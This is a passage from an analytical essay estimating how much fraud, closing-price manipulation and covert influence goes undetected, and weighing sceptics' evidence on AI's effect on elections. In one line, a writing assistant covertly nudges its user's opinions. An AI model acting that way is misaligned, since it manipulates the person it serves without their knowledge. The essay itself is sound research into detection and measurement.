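This calculation assumes that the same share of companies, p, committed fraud in both groups. If d is the normal chance that a fraud comes to light and D is the chance under heavy scrutiny, the share of companies exposed is p × d in the ordinary group and p × D in the Andersen group. Dividing the first share by the second gives d / D. Since D cannot be more than 1, d cannot be more than this ratio.

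Suppose frauds come to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients. Then at most a third of frauds normally come to light. If the heavy scrutiny of former Andersen clients found only half of their frauds, then only a sixth of frauds would normally come to light.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of frauds are detected in normal times (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They infer that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any court reached a verdict. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detection rate at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

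The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Earlier studies support this, as they found no difference in how often the two groups had to correct their accounts. But if Andersen's clients had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, a ratio of one third would mean that up to half of frauds normally come to light.

A leak could provide a similar shock for AI-enabled exploitation. If somebody published the customer list of a large seller of fake accounts, platforms could check how many of those customers they had already caught. The result would apply only to operators who buy from sellers like that one.

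### Separating the offence from the chance of getting caught

Some traders buy a share heavily in the last minutes of the day to raise its closing price. Fund managers have a motive to do this because closing prices are used to calculate their funds' performance and often their pay. To estimate how often it happens, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, used a model with separate equations for committing the offence and getting caught.

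In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 have high IQs and 50 have low IQs. Each half contains ten manipulators, who are the only people in it with a taste for risk. The authorities catch nine of the low-IQ manipulators but only one of the high-IQ ones, so counting only those caught gives 10 manipulators when there are 20.

An analyst can get a better estimate by starting with the low-IQ half, where detection works well and nine of the ten risk-takers turned out to be manipulators. The high-IQ half also has ten risk-takers, so it probably has about nine manipulators too. The total is then about 18, which is close to the true number. This method works because IQ affects only the chance of getting caught, and a taste for risk affects only the chance of offending.

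In the real model, an unusual price jump at the close makes detection more likely, but the jump is visible only after the trader has decided to manipulate. The end of a quarter, by contrast, gives fund managers a reason to manipulate. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš fitted the model to 184 prosecuted instances on American and Canadian exchanges. They estimate that traders manipulated about 1.1% of closing prices, and that there were between 308 and 326 unprosecuted instances for each prosecuted one.

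The model cannot separate cases that nobody detected from cases that a regulator detected and dropped, and regulators told the researchers that they often lack evidence of intent. The estimate therefore does not mean that regulators failed to notice more than 99% of the manipulation. The 184 instances also come from only eight legal cases, so a few unusual offenders could strongly influence the result.

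The study also shows how counts of known cases can mislead. A 1% rise in a regulator's budget was associated with 2% less manipulation and a 1.5% higher rate of prosecution. Together, these imply a slight fall in the number of prosecutions (0.98 × 1.015 ≈ 0.995). Someone who looked only at the number of prosecutions might think the extra money had achieved nothing.

### Asking victims whether they complained

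Researchers can estimate how much consumer fraud goes unreported by asking the public whether they have lost money to fraud and whether they reported it. If 5% of victims report, each report stands for 20 frauds. The US Federal Trade Commission adjusts its figures in a similar way. Older Americans reported losing about $1.9 billion to fraud in 2023, and the agency put their true losses at between $7.1 billion and $61.5 billion. The range is wide largely because victims of big losses may be much more likely to report than victims of small ones.

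A survey can count only people who know they were deceived. It would miss the songwriter who lost $12 to Michael Smith's fake plays, the resident who never heard about an email sent in their name, and the person whose writing assistant nudged their opinions.

### How far these figures apply to AI

The corporate fraud data run from about 1997 to 2005 and the manipulated closing prices from 1998 to 2005, so both predate current AI by two decades. The consumer fraud figures are from 2023, when AI was much weaker. Only the latest NATO centre test is recent, and it measured bought accounts, not AI agents with lasting personas.

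The undetected or unpunished share was large in all of these studies, so it is unlikely to be small for AI-enabled exploitation. But nobody has measured the share for AI-enabled cases, and the older rates cannot be assumed to apply. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce and more varied, which should increase the number that go undetected, but it also helps the people searching for them.

### Why hidden operations might not matter

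Even if most influence operations go unnoticed, they may change very little. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have greatly overestimated the effect of generative AI on elections in democracies. Their case does not depend on platforms catching most operations, because they think political persuasion usually fails, whoever attempts it.

Candidates and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, but there is little good evidence that such spending persuades anyone. A review of 40 field experiments by Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In a later experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. To change the result of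 an election, a hidden foreign operation with a few thousand fake accounts would have to be much more effective than these campaigns.

AI-generated misinformation would have to compete for voters' limited attention, and most voters rely on a few sources they already trust. The people who see a lot of false stories tend to be those who look for them. They already have plenty to choose from, since anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph without AI.

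Simon and Altay doubt that closer relationships with chatbots will change this. People are closer to their spouses than to any chatbot, yet there is limited evidence that spouses change their politics to match each other's. People mostly choose partners who already agree with them.

Commentators' forecasts of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" in 2024 also proved wrong. Researchers found AI-generated content in only about 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation in Britain's general election. On Meta's platforms, AI accounted for less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers identified.

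These counts are weaker evidence than the persuasion experiments. Fact-checkers can count a false post as AI-made only if they recognise it as such, so 1% is a minimum. The counts of viral posts also exclude private conversations with chatbots, and in experiments published since, those conversations have changed opinions more than campaign videos usually do. Simon and Altay concede that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones.

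### The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016

The best test of a real covert operation is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), the source of the earlier figures on the agency. The study surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the 2016 presidential campaign and matched their answers to the posts that had appeared in each person's feed.

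The top 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian posts, and the top 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, were the most exposed. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not detectably change their opinions or their votes. The researchers estimated that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point drop to a 0.78-point rise. This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a half-point shift towards Trump, which is within the interval.

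Twitter's limited reach supports the sceptics' case. Only about 21% of American adults used it, so even if 0.78% of users, the upper end of the interval, had switched from Clinton to Trump, that would have been about 0.16% of all adults. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap would have moved by about 0.33 points. That is less than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin but more than his margin of about 0.2 points in Michigan, so it could just have decided one state, but not the election.

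Eady and colleagues studied only Twitter, and their results do not cover the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. They could not randomise who saw the posts, so they report an association without claiming to have measured cause and effect.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The most visible political use of AI in the 2026 US midterm elections was advertising that domestic sponsors bought openly. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing Poynter, reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave.

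This supports the sceptics' view that politicians are a bigger source of misleading content than covert foreign actors. It also means their observation that campaigns made little use of AI is out of date. The ads often disclosed their sponsor but not their use of AI. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, Fortune reported.

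The amount spent on the ads doesn't show how many votes they changed. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes how researchers are trying to improve the evidence by collecting AI-made material directly from the political consultants who produce it. They began partly because they thought the stories about deepfakes were overblown, but they also think nobody yet has the data to say how AI affects elections.

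### Could anyone have seen a half-point shift?

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the polls would probably have shown it. That is right for a huge effect, but the absence of evidence means little for a small one, because the polls would look much the same with or without it.

Suppose a hidden campaign persuades 0.5% of voters to switch from candidate A to candidate B in the last days before an election. A's lead falls by one percentage point. If 10 million people vote, those 50,000 switches change the margin by 100,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close race.

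A single poll of 1,500 people has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could not reveal a one-point change. If polls had no other source of error, it would take about 51 polls before the switch and 51 after it for that change to be statistically significant. Real polls also tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared error. In 2020, national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about four points.

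Suppose the error in polling averages of the lead normally has a standard deviation of 3 points, and people become suspicious only when B beats the polls by more than 5 points. Someone initially thinks the campaign is equally likely to have worked or done nothing, then sees an election with no such surprise.

| What the hidden campaign did | Chance of no surprise | Probability that it worked, given no surprise |
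|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of voters switched | 91% | 49% |
| 5% of voters switched | 5% | 5% |
| Nothing | 95% | – |

Seeing nothing unusual almost disproves the large effect, but it lowers the probability of the small one only from 50% to 49%. The example also makes detection easier by assuming that the voters switched too late for pollsters to notice. If they had switched a month earlier, both the polls and the result would have included the shift, and there would have been no discrepancy to find.

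The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more generally that organisations are adding generative AI to processes that are already complicated, so when the results change, it is hard to trace the change back to the AI.

Even a small effect can be measured. A randomised experiment with about 157,000 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point in how they voted, and the largest advertising experiments have been bigger than that. But those experiments have not tested covert campaigns, because researchers can't control who sees a campaign that nobody has found.

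### What sceptics say about a threat nobody can measure

A sceptic can accept all this arithmetic and still object to the conclusions people draw from it. If people take a quiet election as a sign that manipulation was subtle and a surprising one as a sign that it worked, no result could ever count against the threat. A government also couldn't tell how much to spend on countering the threat or whether its measures had helped. The same reasoning would justify action against any number of other invisible influences on voters.

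Alarm can also do harm. Simon and Altay cite a survey from the 2024 US election in which four out of five respondents were worried about AI and election misinformation, and those who read more news about AI were more worried. People who believe that AI has corrupted an election may reject the result or stop voting, even if AI had no effect on it. Eady and colleagues likewise suggest that foreign campaigns may succeed by provoking a domestic reaction, in which case exaggerating a campaign would help it succeed.

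Evidence on the damage from alarm is also thin. Simon and Altay expect that damage to be small compared with the other reasons people have lost trust in institutions. They also allow that the predicted harm may have failed to occur partly because of the warnings before 2024.

The sceptics' case about elections should not be extended to harms that don't depend on persuasion. Smith's fake plays took millions of dollars from other musicians without persuading anyone. A forged public comment misuses a resident's name even if the board ignores it. Governments can act on such harms without settling whether hidden campaigns change votes, and measures such as checking who owns an account would often help against both these harms and hidden campaigns.

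### Observations that would favour each side

Both sides could say in advance what would change their minds.

| Observation | Would favour concern | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers plant AI-run personas with a platform's permission | The platform misses most of them for months | It finds most of them within weeks |
| AI companies and platforms compare full lists of cases | Few cases appear on more than one list | Most appear on several |
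| A leak reveals a contractor's past operations | Undiscovered ones reached large audiences | Undiscovered ones had almost no readers |
| Researchers match surveys to people's feeds or chats | Exposure is broad and includes undecided voters | A few committed supporters account for most of it |
| A large randomised study measures votes | It finds a shift of half a point or more | It rules out a shift of even a tenth of a point |

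The last of these would be the most informative and the hardest to arrange. For example, a platform that discovers a live network could hide the network's posts from a random half of users immediately and from the other half a few days later, then survey both groups. The platform would knowingly leave some people exposed for longer, which is difficult to defend just before an election. It would be easier to defend months earlier, or if the platform would have needed several days to remove the network anyway.
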